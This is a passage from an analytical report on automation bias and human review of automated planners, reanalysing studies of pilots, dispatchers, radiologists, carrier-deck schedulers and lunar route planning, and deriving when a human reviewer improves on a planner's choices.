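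The evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the cockpit experiment, holding pilots accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Airline pilots are already accountable for their decisions at work, so an experimenter's instruction may add little to their sense of responsibility.

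In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that teaching people about automation bias and the mistakes it causes reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

More recent evidence comes mainly from medicine. In 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues published *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those who received sound advice. The training did not remove the bias, but the trial had no untrained group,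 so it doesn't show whether the training reduced it.

Expertise seems to reduce the bias without eliminating it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When that rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

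Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on experts more directly in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. The advice improved their estimates on average, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led an expert to give up a correct first estimate. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that an average improvement like this can hide rare but severe failures.

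### How to tell the explanations apart

Both explanations can account for A9's final step. He may have gone back to the eastern route because he trusted a route that came from a computer, or because it was the first detour he had seen and the only one he had not rejected. The computer's route always came first, so the experiment could not separate the effects of its source and its timing.

If automation bias is the main cause, pilots should accept the eastern route more often when they believe a computer produced it than when they believe a dispatcher did. They should also accept it less often after a warning about the bias, as the people in the training experiment did. But automation bias can't explain S6, who chose the eastern route without any advice.

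In Layton and colleagues' explanation, when and how a route is presented matters more than its source. A finished route from a dispatcher, shown at the start, should mislead pilots about as often as one from a computer. Pilots should also make some of the same mistakes unaided, as S6 did, and drawing routes by hand should help in some situations and hurt in others. The explanation fits the false fire warning less well. Those pilots had only a warning and a few instruments that contradicted it to consider, rather than a large number of possible routes, and they acted on the warning.

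An experiment could test the two explanations by showing every pilot the same eastern route but varying its stated source and when they see it. Half of the pilots would be told that it came from a computer and half that it came from a dispatcher. Within each half, some would see it at the start and others only after drawing their own route. Automation bias would gain support if the stated source affected how often pilots accepted the route, and the explanation from Layton and his co-authors would gain support if the timing did. Both effects might appear, since a pilot can trust a computer too much and also compare routes badly.

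## How much do the pilot and dispatcher studies prove?

Both explanations of why pilots chose the poor eastern route assume that the computer's suggestion made them more likely to choose it. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic design chose that route, compared with one of the ten sketchers, which is too small a difference to prove this. Case 1, where following the computer did no harm, provides better evidence that suggestions change pilots' choices.

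### Four pilots against one

Layton and colleagues end their paper by warning that a design could "induce 40% of the pilots studied to select a poor flight plan". "Induce" is too strong, because one sketcher chose the same route without any suggestion. At most, the design accounts for the difference between the groups, three pilots in ten. The researchers report no significance test for that difference.

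A Fisher exact test suits numbers this small. If the design made no difference, the same five pilots would have chosen the eastern route whichever version they used. Random assignment would still have put at least four of the five in the automatic group about 15% of the time, and at least four in the sketching group another 15%. Chance alone would therefore produce a difference at least this large in about 30% of experiments, which is a two-sided p-value of about 0.30, calculated here from the published counts. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 to call a difference significant.

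The difference is still not statistically significant when the constraints design is included. Seven of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer chose the eastern one, compared with one of the ten who could not, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.21.

The suggestion may still have had an effect. With one poor choice among the sketchers, the difference would have been significant only if at least seven of the ten pilots with the automatic design had accepted the eastern route. If automatic suggestions raise the rate of poor choices from 10% to 40%, an experiment with ten pilots in each group would detect this only about 15% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 40 pilots in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points fewer poor choices to 60 points more, so the data are compatible with anything from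 a slight benefit to a very large harm.

### Where the design did change the choice

The table gives the route choices in all four cases. The exact tests, also calculated here, extend Fisher's method to three groups.

| Case and choice | Sketching design | Constraints design | Automatic design | Published p-value | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Took the computer's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | below 0.004 | below 0.001 |
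| 2. Went south, into the headwind | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | below 0.044 | 0.09 |
| 3. Took the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | none | 0.45 |
| 4. Went north, as the computer suggested | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | none | 0.72 |

The result in Case 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Pilots who could get a route from the computer nearly always took it, while most of those who drew their own chose a different route.

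The evidence from Case 2 is weaker than its published p-value suggests. Layton and colleagues used a chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with those expected if the design made no difference. The test is approximate, and a common rule of thumb is to trust it only when the expected counts are at least five. Only five of the 30 pilots went south, so the expected count was less than two per group. The exact test, which avoids this approximation, gives a p-value of 0.09. Comparing the sketchers with the other 20 pilots combined gives 0.03. That comparison is fair because the researchers had predicted before the experiment that sketchers might miss the headwinds and go south. The computer's search probably did help pilots find the faster route, but a few different choices could have changed the result.

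The paper also contains p-values for how widely the pilots explored and which displays they opened, making seven in all. The more tests researchers run, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. A simple precaution is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.007 here. Only the p-value for the choice of route in Case 1 is below that.

The computer's route clearly influenced pilots in a case where both kinds of route were reasonable. In the case where following it was a mistake, the apparent influence could be due to chance. Connecting the two cases requires assuming that the suggestion affected pilots' thinking in the same way in both. The recordings give some support for this. According to Layton and colleagues, pilots who saw the computer's suggestion in Cases 1 and 3 reasoned less about the uncertainty of the forecast, or not at all.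 However, this is an interpretation of what pilots said aloud, and a pilot may have a doubt without mentioning it.

The pilot data provide even less evidence about whether it matters that a suggestion appears unrequested. In Case 1, nine pilots took the computer's route with each of the two designs that suggested one. In Case 3, the figures were three and four. The constraints group might have been more easily misled, because some of its pilots entered looser limits and received the western route instead.

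### The dispatchers

The obvious remedy was to test more people, so the researchers recruited dispatchers. Dispatchers plan routes every day, and repeating the study with them could show whether the pilots' difficulties came from inexperience with planning on a screen.

The NASA report on the repeat, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (1993), covers 27 dispatchers. Its abstract lists five questions: when the computer's suggestions influence a dispatcher's planning, for better or worse; how they change the dispatcher's thinking; how valuable the test bed's general design is; how valuable its particular features are; and how well dispatchers recognise that a flight needs a new plan and find a suitable one. The abstract doesn't answer them, so it offers no evidence on whether dispatchers rejected the eastern route more often than pilots did.

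Smith and colleagues (1997) analyzed the 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots together and concluded that an early recommendation from the computer can have a significant impact on a person's decisions and, if the recommendation is poor, can strongly influence the person to make a poor decision. These conclusions go further than the pilot data on both the timing of a suggestion and the harm it does, so the dispatchers may have supplied the missing evidence. But the abstract gives no counts for each design, no p-values and no comparison of the two professions. "Significant" may mean statistically significant or just "important".

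A made-up example shows how much the missing counts could matter. Suppose the dispatchers were divided evenly among the designs, and four of nine with the automatic design chose the eastern route, against one of nine sketchers, nearly the same proportions as among the pilots. The combined figures would be 8 of 19 against 2 of 19, with a p-value of about 0.06. One more dispatcher choosing that route with the automatic design would lower the p-value to about 0.03. The abstract is compatible with either result, and with much stronger ones.

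The pilot paper and the joint analysis are also not independent confirmations, because the same 30 pilots make up more than half of the joint sample. Only the dispatchers' results are new.

### Comparison with the planner alone

Layton and colleagues did not include a condition in which the planner's route took effect without review. But the routes on the automatic group's screens show that, at the planner's default settings, flights would have taken a sound route in three cases and the poor eastern route every time in Case 3.

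In Case 3, review cut the number of poor eastern routes from ten in ten to four in ten. With so few pilots, the rejection rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%. The researchers also grouped every route except the eastern one as "other", so the six pilots who rejected the eastern route did not necessarily choose good plans. That category also includes the sketcher who planned a wasteful route around the whole storm system.

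Reviewers can also spoil good plans. In the other three cases, the automatic group received 30 sound suggestions and accepted 26. Layton and colleagues considered the four replacements acceptable, so by their standard the reviewers did no harm. Two of the four, the southern routes in Case 4, were slightly worse on fuel than the computer's. Thirty reviews are too few to rule out occasional harm. Even if the reviews were independent, a true harm rate of nearly 10% could produce no harmful changes in 30 reviews, and these came from only ten people.

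The planner had a mixed record against people planning by hand. In Case 2, its route would have saved time and fuel compared with the routes of the four sketchers who went south, but in Case 3, nine of the ten sketchers avoided the route it would have suggested.

The result in Case 3 depends heavily on the default settings. With the looser settings that produced the western route, the planner alone would have produced a good route every time, and a reviewer could hardly have improved on it. Those looser settings might have produced a bad route in other weather, since the software would still have treated the forecast as certain. So "the planner alone" here means this planner with its default settings.

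In these comparisons, four reviewers approved a poor plan, which is enough to refute the claim that a human in the loop guarantees a good decision. That conclusion doesn't require a significance test, because it doesn't depend on why they approved the plan or how often sketchers made the same choice.

The studies also don't support the idea that people make a planner worse. In Case 3, the pilots improved on the planner's suggestion. But the experiment can't show whether review helps on average, because the researchers chose the cases so that the planner's suggestion was poor in one out of four. An airline would need to know how often that happens on real flights.

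### One storm, one afternoon, one pilot

The researchers tested 30 pilots but only one situation in which the planner failed, a single storm pattern between Cheyenne and San Antonio. A larger sample would have made the 40% more precise, but the figure would still have applied only to that situation. They had also designed it as a demanding test, with drawbacks to either choice. Pilots might have rejected a poor route more often if there had been an obviously better one. The map in Case 3 showed both storms, and pilots might have rejected the route less often if the planner's mistake had involved something that was not on their screens.

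The order of the cases also makes the results harder to interpret. Every pilot saw Case 3 third, so those with the automatic design had already received two sound suggestions. This may have made them more trusting, but it also gave them time to learn the drawing tools, which may have made the third suggestion easier to check. If the researchers had varied the order, they could have compared pilots who saw the poor suggestion first with those who saw it later. An airline pilot might see hundreds of good suggestions before a bad one, so any effect of growing trust could be much stronger in service than in the experiment.

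The researchers themselves judged the eastern route to be poor and picked the case for that reason. Pilots who had chosen the route agreed in the debriefing, which is good evidence, although being asked to review all the routes again may have hinted that something was wrong with their first choice. It would have been a stronger check if other experts had graded the routes without knowing who or what had produced them. The researchers could also have simulated each route under many possible storm patterns and counted how often the aircraft had to turn back.

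The pilots had little chance to learn the planner's weaknesses in the short session, and the description the experimenter read out did not mention that the software ignored forecast error. A pilot who had used the planner for a year might have learned to distrust it near changeable storms, or might have stopped checking it. The pilots were also thinking aloud on camera, with no aircraft to fly at the same time, so they may have been more careful than they would be on a busy flight.

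Each pilot also worked alone. An airline captain has a co-pilot, a dispatcher and air traffic control, any of whom might object to a route between two severe storms, although Skitka and Mosier found with crews of two that a second person does not always prevent errors. A crew on a real flight would also have had time to reconsider. In Case 3 the pilots chose a route two minutes after take-off, when the worst storms were still hundreds of miles away, so they could have changed it later. The experiment measured how often pilots accepted a poor plan, not how often they would have flown it to the end.

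## What do other studies of people and automated planners find?

Layton and colleagues tested one planner and one situation in which it failed. Other researchers have since studied planners for moonwalks, aircraft-carrier decks, emergency landings and standard routing puzzles. People did slightly worse than the planner would have done alone in some of these experiments, and much better in others. The results depend partly on what each planner's model left out and partly on how the researchers decided which plan was best.

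### Routes for a moonwalk

Márquez (2007), in *Human-Automation Collaboration*, tested a route-planning tool for astronauts on 27 volunteers, most of them graduate students. Each had to find the cheapest route across a lunar map from a start to a goal, avoiding obstacles and passing through a marked area. "Cost" here meant poor lighting. An astronaut sees the ground best when the sun is high and off to one side, so the tool scored the lighting as

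(cos 2φ + 2) × (cos 2θ + 2),

where φ is the height of the sun relative to the slope and θ is the angle between the sun and the direction of travel. When both angles are 90°, each bracket equals 1 and the score is 1, the best possible. When both are zero, with the sun low and straight ahead, each bracket equals 3 and the score is 9. An easier version of the task used only the first bracket.

Each volunteer planned four routes. For the first two, they clicked waypoints one by one while the software calculated the cost, much as pilots did with the sketching design. For the other two, they chose a single point in the marked area, and the computer found the lowest-cost path from the start through that point to the goal. Márquez then compared the cost of each submitted route with that of the lowest-cost route the software could find.

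Hand-drawn routes exceeded the lowest possible score by 4.9% with the easier formula and 15.5% with the full one. With computer-generated paths, the excess was about 0.25% for both formulas, and people finished in an average of 162 seconds instead of 242.

Márquez compared every route with the software's own best path, which guaranteed part of this result. The software alone would have matched that path exactly, and a person could only match it or do worse. The experiment shows that the computer was much better than people at minimising a formula, but it can't show whether people would have noticed if the formula had been wrong.

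After each route, the volunteers answered two questions, for example about where the sun had been or how a change would affect the cost. On average they got 3.2 out of four right after drawing by hand and 2.3 after using the computer's paths. Márquez treats this drop as a sign of automation bias, but following the computer was not a mistake here, because its paths were nearly perfect. The scores suggest that people learned less about the problem when they used the computer's paths. That might make them slower to recognise a bad path, but no one in the study received one. The trials with computer-generated paths also came last and had different questions, so tiredness or harder questions could explain part of the drop.

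When people drew paths by hand, they spent between 40% and 50% of their time moving, adding and deleting waypoints to see how the cost changed. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a result depends on each input. With the computer's paths, they mostly stopped adjusting individual waypoints. Instead, they tried different points in the marked area and compared the complete routes the computer produced.

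Márquez argues that adjusting a route by hand helps people understand the problem, and that losing this habit contributed to the lower scores. But adjusting didn't clearly affect the quality of the routes. When people drew routes by hand, those who kept adjusting one did no better than those who drew several and picked the best.

### Working with figures known to be wrong

In *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, Cummings, Marquez and Roy note that Apollo astronauts had to cut some moonwalks short because their maps were inaccurate and they could not find their way. Future planning software will also depend on imperfect maps and estimates, so the researchers tested how people cope when the software's figures are wrong.

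Their 34 participants, again mostly graduate students, drew every route by hand. They never saw a computer-suggested route, but the tool calculated the cost of whatever they drew. It did this in one of four ways:

- the length of the route;
- the walking time, which also depends on the slope;
- the energy the astronaut would use;
- that energy multiplied by a score for the lighting.

The figures were accurate in the first four trials but not in two more, which repeated the walking-time and energy-and-lighting tasks. The researchers told everyone that the figures were inaccurate and showed them examples of how far the predicted costs were from the real ones.

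In the energy-and-lighting task, the average route was 6.5% worse than the best possible route with accurate figures and 10.5% worse with inaccurate ones. In the walking-time task, the averages were 26% with accurate figures and 22% with inaccurate ones, which is not a significant difference. Practice may have hidden some of the harm from inaccurate figures, because those trials came last and reused the earlier start and goal on a rotated map.

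The harm is easier to see in how people revised their routes. With accurate figures, only 2% of the submitted routes were worse than the person's first attempt. With inaccurate figures, six of the 34 people made their walking-time route worse, by an average of 17%, and 12 made their energy-and-lighting route worse, by an average of 3%. They knew the figures were wrong, but they could not tell from this when to stop revising. A reviewer who knows only that a planner ignores forecast error is in a similar position.

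The researchers had expected walking time to be one of the easier tasks, but it was the hardest. They think the cost graph under the map made it difficult. In one example, a small change to a route altered the walking time by 26%, while a larger change to the same route altered another of the costs by only 2.6%. Large swings on the graph encouraged people to keep adjusting, often without finding a much better route.

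The size of these errors is uncertain. For what appear to be the same trials, Márquez reports an average excess of 60% for walking time, while the later article reports 26%. Walking time was the hardest task in both accounts. The experiment tested only people drawing for themselves, so it doesn't show whether they would have accepted a finished route based on the same inaccurate figures.

### Rescheduling an aircraft-carrier deck

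On US aircraft carriers, supervisors reschedule launches and landings from experience, without planning software. For *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program* (2013), Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues consulted more than two dozen experienced Navy personnel and condensed their methods into nine rules of thumb. These include changing as little of the schedule as possible and immediately landing any aircraft with a true emergency.

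The researchers compared these rules with an automated planner that decides whether each aircraft should start each task at each possible time. The planner multiplies the completion time of each task by the aircraft's priority and looks for the schedule with the lowest total. An ordinary aircraft has a priority of 3 and one with a dangerous leak has a priority of 5, so delaying a task by ten minutes adds 30 to the total for the ordinary aircraft and 50 for the leaking one. The schedule must also respect limits such as fuel levels and the rule that neighbouring catapults cannot launch at the same time.

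One operator rescheduled a simulated deck in two ways, by applying the nine rules by hand and by using the planner and approving its schedule. There were three scenarios:

- a catapult failed while 20 aircraft were waiting to launch;
- two of 20 returning aircraft developed faults, one a fuel leak and the other a hydraulic failure;
- two aircraft had to launch urgently while 18 others were returning, one of them leaking fuel.

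The researchers ran each combination 30 times, along with a version in which nothing went wrong. They did not run the planner without an operator. The other condition was close to a person working alone, but it had one operator apply the experts' written rules, so it did not test the experts themselves.

The rules did better on 11 of the 17 measures and the planner on three, with no significant difference on the other three. Most of the differences were small. The total time was about the same for both in the scenario with the failed catapult. With the two faulty aircraft, the planner finished in 54.4 minutes and the rules in 55.5. In the most complex scenario, the planner took 47.2 minutes and the rules 45.9.

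The planner's weak results came mostly from what its model omitted. It used average crew arrival times and ignored where crew members actually were, so its launch schedules kept the crew busy for longer. In the complex scenario, it changed the landing position of almost every aircraft. Each change added a little time in the simulation, which the model did not account for, and together the changes cancelled the benefit of moving the leaking aircraft forward. A more thorough search would not have helped much, because the planner's schedules were already within about 2% of the best possible by its own formula. The en-route planner had the same kind of flaw because it ignored forecast error.

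*Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that the planner treated temporarily closed catapults as permanently out of use. In the simulation, a catapult closed when a crew member stepped inside the safety line around it and reopened when the person moved away. The planner scheduled launches without the closed catapult. Under the supervisors' rules, a closed catapult is expected to reopen soon. In the paper's preliminary results, launches were faster with the rules, but landings were faster with the planner.

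The rules were also more cautious. In the scenario with two faulty aircraft, they moved the one with the fuel leak forward 11 places in the landing order, while the planner moved it forward one. The planner saved about a minute overall without any measurable loss of safety, so Ryan and colleagues suggest that the experts may be leaving more margin than they need. But that margin is meant for rare accidents, and 30 runs are too few to judge it. Even if the simulation included an accident with a 1% chance per run, it would not occur in about 74% of 30-run experiments. The pilots in Case 1 had to make a similar trade-off.

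The 30 runs varied because the simulated tasks took random amounts of time, not because different people did the planning. The significance tests therefore show that the two methods produced different results on that deck, but not how a typical supervisor would perform with or without the planner.

### Choosing where to land in an emergency

In an emergency, pilots may have only a minute or two to choose an airport. Watts, Christmann and colleagues (2012), in *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid*, tested a cockpit aid that ranked the possible landing sites and showed a route to each. Eight airline pilots, who averaged about 8,200 flying hours, each played the first officer in eight emergencies, while a recording of the captain described the situation. Some emergencies were familiar from training, such as an engine failure, and others were not, such as a stuck rudder.

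One expert with more than 20,000 flying hours had scored the landing sites in advance, with no time limit. The aid showed pilots these scores, and the researchers graded the pilots' choices against the same ranking. The aid's first suggestion was therefore right by definition, and the aid alone would have had a perfect record. The study did not test pilots without the aid.

The pilots chose the top-ranked site in 58% of the 64 runs and one of the top three in 60 of them. If the ranking was right, having a person choose led to a worse site in 27 runs. In two of the emergencies all eight pilots agreed with the expert, but when there was a fire on board, only one did. The other seven may have been rushed. They may also have cared more about speed than the expert did, since one pilot said that in a fire "the only piece of information necessary is the nearest runway". Watts and colleagues designed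 each emergency to have one clearly best site and believe that most trained pilots would find it if they had enough time. A panel of experts could have tested this, but with only one expert, readers can't tell a pilot's mistake from a reasonable difference of opinion.

The experiment mainly tested a dial that let pilots filter the list by type of landing site. Pilots chose one of the top two sites in 84% of runs with the dial and 66% without it, but with so few pilots this difference was not significant (p = 0.19). All eight pilots still said the dial made the aid better or much better. The pilots who tested the Flight-Planning Test Bed also liked it, including some who had used it to choose a poor route, so users' approval of a tool is weak evidence that it improves their decisions.

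Because the ranking was never wrong, the experiment couldn't test how pilots respond to bad advice. An earlier aid, Chen and Pritchett's Emergency Flight Planner, was closer to the situation in Case 3 because it could load a finished route for the pilot to accept, change or delete. According to Watts and colleagues, tests showed that such routes were effective only if they reflected how pilots structure a plan and what they want from it. Cummings and colleagues cite this aid and the experiment by Layton and colleagues as evidence that people become complacent and rely too much on automation when they no longer create the route themselves.

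Neither summary reports how often pilots followed a bad route, and second-hand accounts can be unreliable. For example, fewer pilots with the constraints design than sketchers explored a second direction in all four cases, but Watts and colleagues write that the constraints group explored more options. Among the studies discussed here, Case 3 is the only one in which researchers counted how many pilots accepted a poor route from a computer.

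### Putting people's strategies into the planner

People can also help before the planner starts. In *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies*, Kim, Banks and Shah asked 36 people, mostly students, to solve two puzzles from an international competition for planning software. One involved flying passengers between cities, and the other involved using satellites to photograph objects in space. Each puzzle had three versions, and twelve people worked on each version. The simplest version counted only the number of actions, another added quantities such as fuel, and the third added actions that take time and can overlap.

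The participants had 30 minutes per puzzle to produce a plan and describe their strategy in their own words. One wrote that each aircraft should visit a city at most once, and another tried to have every passenger meet in the same city. Two experimenters then tried to translate the strategies by hand into a formal language that planning software can read, and succeeded with 53 of the 72. The rest, such as advice to "pass by any bottlenecks", were too vague.

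The software treated each strategy as a soft constraint. It could break the strategy, but this added a penalty to the plan's cost. The researchers set the penalty at 20% of the estimated cost of solving the problem. If they expected a plan to cost 800, breaking a strategy would add 160, so the planner should do it only if this saved more than 160 elsewhere. A hard constraint would have been riskier, because a bad strategy could have made the puzzle impossible to solve.

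The table shows the cost of the plans, with averages in the last two columns. Lower is better, but the rows use different units, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Puzzle and version | Planner alone | Planner with people's strategies | People's own plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, actions only | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 |
| Aircraft, with quantities | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 |
| Aircraft, with time | 806 | 707 | 656 |
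| Satellites, actions only | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Satellites, with quantities | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 |
| Satellites, with time | 51 | 46 | 40.3 |

Adding the strategies significantly reduced the cost in the four harder versions, by about 10% to 16%. In the two simplest versions, the changes were small and not significant. Kim and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.6%, which matches the average for only the four harder versions. The average for all six is about 8%.

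People's own plans had the lowest cost in five of the six rows. In the aircraft puzzle with quantities, their plans cost less than half as much as the planner's, and adding their strategies to the planner closed less than a quarter of the gap. A short description of a strategy evidently leaves out much of what a person does when planning. The researchers chose puzzles that a person could solve in half an hour and offered a prize for the lowest-cost plan. People might lose this advantage on a larger problem or with less time.

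The participants supplied knowledge in advance, and the software made the final plan. A human in the loop usually approves or rejects the planner's output, but none of these participants did. The results therefore support using people's knowledge in planning, but they are not evidence that a final human check improves a plan.

### Steering a scheduler by changing its goals

Kim's participants told the planner some features of a good plan. A person can also tell a planner what matters most. In the carrier-deck system that Ryan and colleagues describe, the operator sorts four groups (airborne aircraft, aircraft on deck, crew and support vehicles) into five levels of importance. The software turns this ranking into weights in the total it minimises. The operator can also ask for particular aircraft to go earlier or later. Before accepting a proposed schedule, the operator compares it with the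 current one.

Ranking groups is easier than choosing numerical weights, and it lets the operator respond to events the designers could not have put into a fixed formula. If many aircraft are returning low on fuel, for example, the operator can move airborne aircraft to the top of the ranking. But the deck experiments compared the whole system with manual rules, so they don't show how much the ranking contributed.

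Kim and colleagues cite two other studies of steering with encouraging results, though on different measures. In a 2012 study by Clare and colleagues, people who could set priorities among a scheduler's goals were more aware of the situation and more satisfied. In a 2010 study by Cummings and Bruni, performance improved when people could accept or reject schedules and choose from a library of rules of thumb. Only the second finding concerns performance, and an operator who is well informed and pleased with the tool can still get a poor schedule.

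Cummings and colleagues describe related experiments on delivery routes, in which people understood the problem better when they could modify the computer's solutions. Almost every participant used a different strategy, which made it hard to tell what kind of steering worked best.

### Where people helped and where they did not

The table compares these experiments with Case 3 of the pilot study.

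| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues, Case 3 | 30 pilots | People drawing routes; people with a planner. The default suggestion shows what the planner alone would have done | Six of ten pilots rejected the planner's poor route; nine of ten sketchers avoided it |
| Márquez | 27 volunteers | People drawing routes; people with a planner. The planner alone had no excess cost by definition | 4.9% to 15.5% above the minimum by hand; about 0.25% with the planner |
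| Cummings and colleagues | 34 volunteers | People drawing routes with accurate and inaccurate cost figures; no planner-generated routes | Inaccurate figures made one task worse, and some people's revisions did harm |
| Ryan and colleagues | One operator, 30 runs per condition | An operator using experts' rules; an operator with a planner; no planner alone | Rules better on 11 of 17 measures, planner better on three |
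| Watts and colleagues | Eight pilots | People with a planner only. The planner alone was right by definition | Pilots chose the top-ranked site in 58% of runs |
| Kim and colleagues | 36 volunteers | People alone; planner alone; planner with people's strategies | Strategies helped in four of six versions; people's own plans were cheapest in five |

People contributed most when they could supply something the planner lacked. On the carrier deck, supervisors' rules reflect their knowledge that a blocked catapult soon reopens and that every change to the landing order takes time. The planner's formula did not account for either fact. In Kim's puzzles, the software had a complete description of the problem but could not search enough possible plans, and people's strategies directed it towards better ones.

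The planner had no such gap in the studies by Márquez and Watts. The researchers defined the best answer as the one the software found or displayed, so people had no errors to catch and any disagreement counted against them. This fairly tests how well people use good advice. It also shows that review has a downside when the planner is right, but it can't measure the benefit of review when the planner is wrong.

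When people contribute may also matter. In Kim's experiment they contributed early, and the planner could override a bad strategy at a penalty. Even in the least successful version, the average cost rose by only 2.5%. The pilots in the other studies chose after seeing the computer's suggestion, and nothing in the software limited the harm if they chose badly. The tasks differ too much to show that contributing early is safer. Kim and colleagues are also the only researchers in the table who measured people alone, the planner alone and the two together, but nobody in their experiment reviewed the planner's work.

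## When does human review improve on the planner's own choice?

Whether review produces more good plans depends on how often the reviewer corrects bad plans, how often they spoil good ones, and how many of each the planner produces. Combining these rates with a little algebra helps explain why people who work with AI systems usually do better than they would alone, yet often do worse than the system would alone.

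### The review condition

Three numbers describe the situation:

- *a* is the share of cases in which the planner's plan is good;
- *k* is the share of good plans that the reviewer keeps, or replaces with equally good ones;
- *c* is the share of bad plans that the reviewer replaces with good ones.

Without review, the share of good plans is *a*. With review, it is

ak + (1 − a)c,

where the first term counts the good plans that survive and the second counts the bad plans that the reviewer fixes. This total exceeds *a* only if

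(1 − a)c > a(1 − k).

In words, the reviewer must correct more plans than he or she spoils. Dividing both sides by (1 − a)(1 − k) gives a version that is easier to use:

c / (1 − k) > a / (1 − a).

Human review improves on the planner's own choice when the reviewer's chance of fixing a bad plan, divided by their chance of spoiling a good one, is greater than the odds that the planner is right. If the planner is right nine times out of ten, those odds are 9 to 1, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to fix a bad plan as to spoil a good one.

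Case 3 suggests that *c* is 0.6, because six of the ten pilots with the automatic design rejected the poor route. If *k* is 0.95, the reviewer spoils one good plan in 20, and is 12 times as likely to fix a bad plan as to spoil a good one (0.6 divided by 0.05). Review then helps only if the planner is right less than 12 times in 13, or about 92% of the time. The table shows how the same reviewer would affect 10,000 plans from planners of different quality.

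| Good plans from the planner alone | Bad plans corrected | Good plans spoiled | Good plans after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 8,800 |
| 9,000 | 600 | 450 | 9,150 |
| 9,500 | 300 | 475 | 9,325 |
| 9,900 | 60 | 495 | 9,465 |

The last column keeps rising as the planner improves, even after review starts to do harm. An airline that recorded only the plans it finally used would see steady progress and would not notice that reviewing the best planner's choices left it with 435 fewer good plans in every 10,000.

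These inputs are illustrative. The 0.6 assumes that every pilot who rejected the poor route chose a good one, which the published counts don't establish. If one of the six chose another bad route, *c* would be 0.5 and the threshold would fall to 91%. The small sample adds much more uncertainty, because the 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate is about 26% to 88%, which puts the threshold between 84% and 95%.

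The value of *k* is an assumption. None of the pilots' 30 reviews of sound suggestions did harm, which is compatible with any *k* from about 0.90 to 1. A *k* of 0.90 would put the threshold at 86%, and with a *k* of 1 review could never reduce the number of good plans. In the experiment, the planner's suggestions were sound in three cases out of four, a rate well below any of these thresholds. Review therefore raised the number of good plans in the automatic group from 30 to 36 out of 40, if all six pilots who rejected the poor route chose well.

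### What happens as the planner improves

As the planner improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more good plans to spoil. Once the planner is right 99% of the time, a reviewer with a *c* of 0.6 must leave at least 99.4% of the good plans unharmed to break even. Catching more errors hardly helps at that point. In the bottom row of the table, a reviewer who caught every bad plan would gain only 40 more good plans, while one who spoiled 1% of the good plans instead of 5% would save 396.

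The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer's attention doesn't depend on the planner's quality, but in practice it may. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, notes that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, so *c* may fall as bad plans become rarer. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

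Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested something similar by hiring 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job applications with AI tools of different quality, according to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that experienced recruiters benefited from the weaker AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when both had the stronger one. Ethan Mollick, whom Collins quotes, makes the broader claim that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

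Inattention does not by itself make review harmful, though. A reviewer who stops looking closely will miss more bad plans but will also interfere with fewer good ones. A reviewer who approves everything has a *c* of 0 and a *k* of 1, so the airline pays for the review but gets exactly the plans the planner made. Review lowers the number of good plans only if the reviewer keeps overruling the planner without being selective enough about when to do it.

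Few studies measure both how often reviewers catch errors and how often the same reviewers reject correct choices. *EduPanel* (2026) comes close. In its experiment, experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. If every flag led to a replacement, and every replacement for an error was right, these experts would improve on a system only if it was correct less than about 81% of the time. This estimate is rough because flagging an error is easier than fixing it, and the experts often recognised a problem without changing their own ratings. They might also decide, on a second look, to keep some of the correct assessments they had flagged.

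### When one error costs more than the other

Counting good plans treats every error as equally serious. In flight planning they seldom are. A pilot who replaces a good route with a less efficient one may lose eight minutes to a headwind, as in Case 2, whereas a pilot who approves a bad route may fly between two merging storms. If missing a bad plan costs *R* times as much as spoiling a good one, review is worthwhile when

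R(1 − a)c > a(1 − k).

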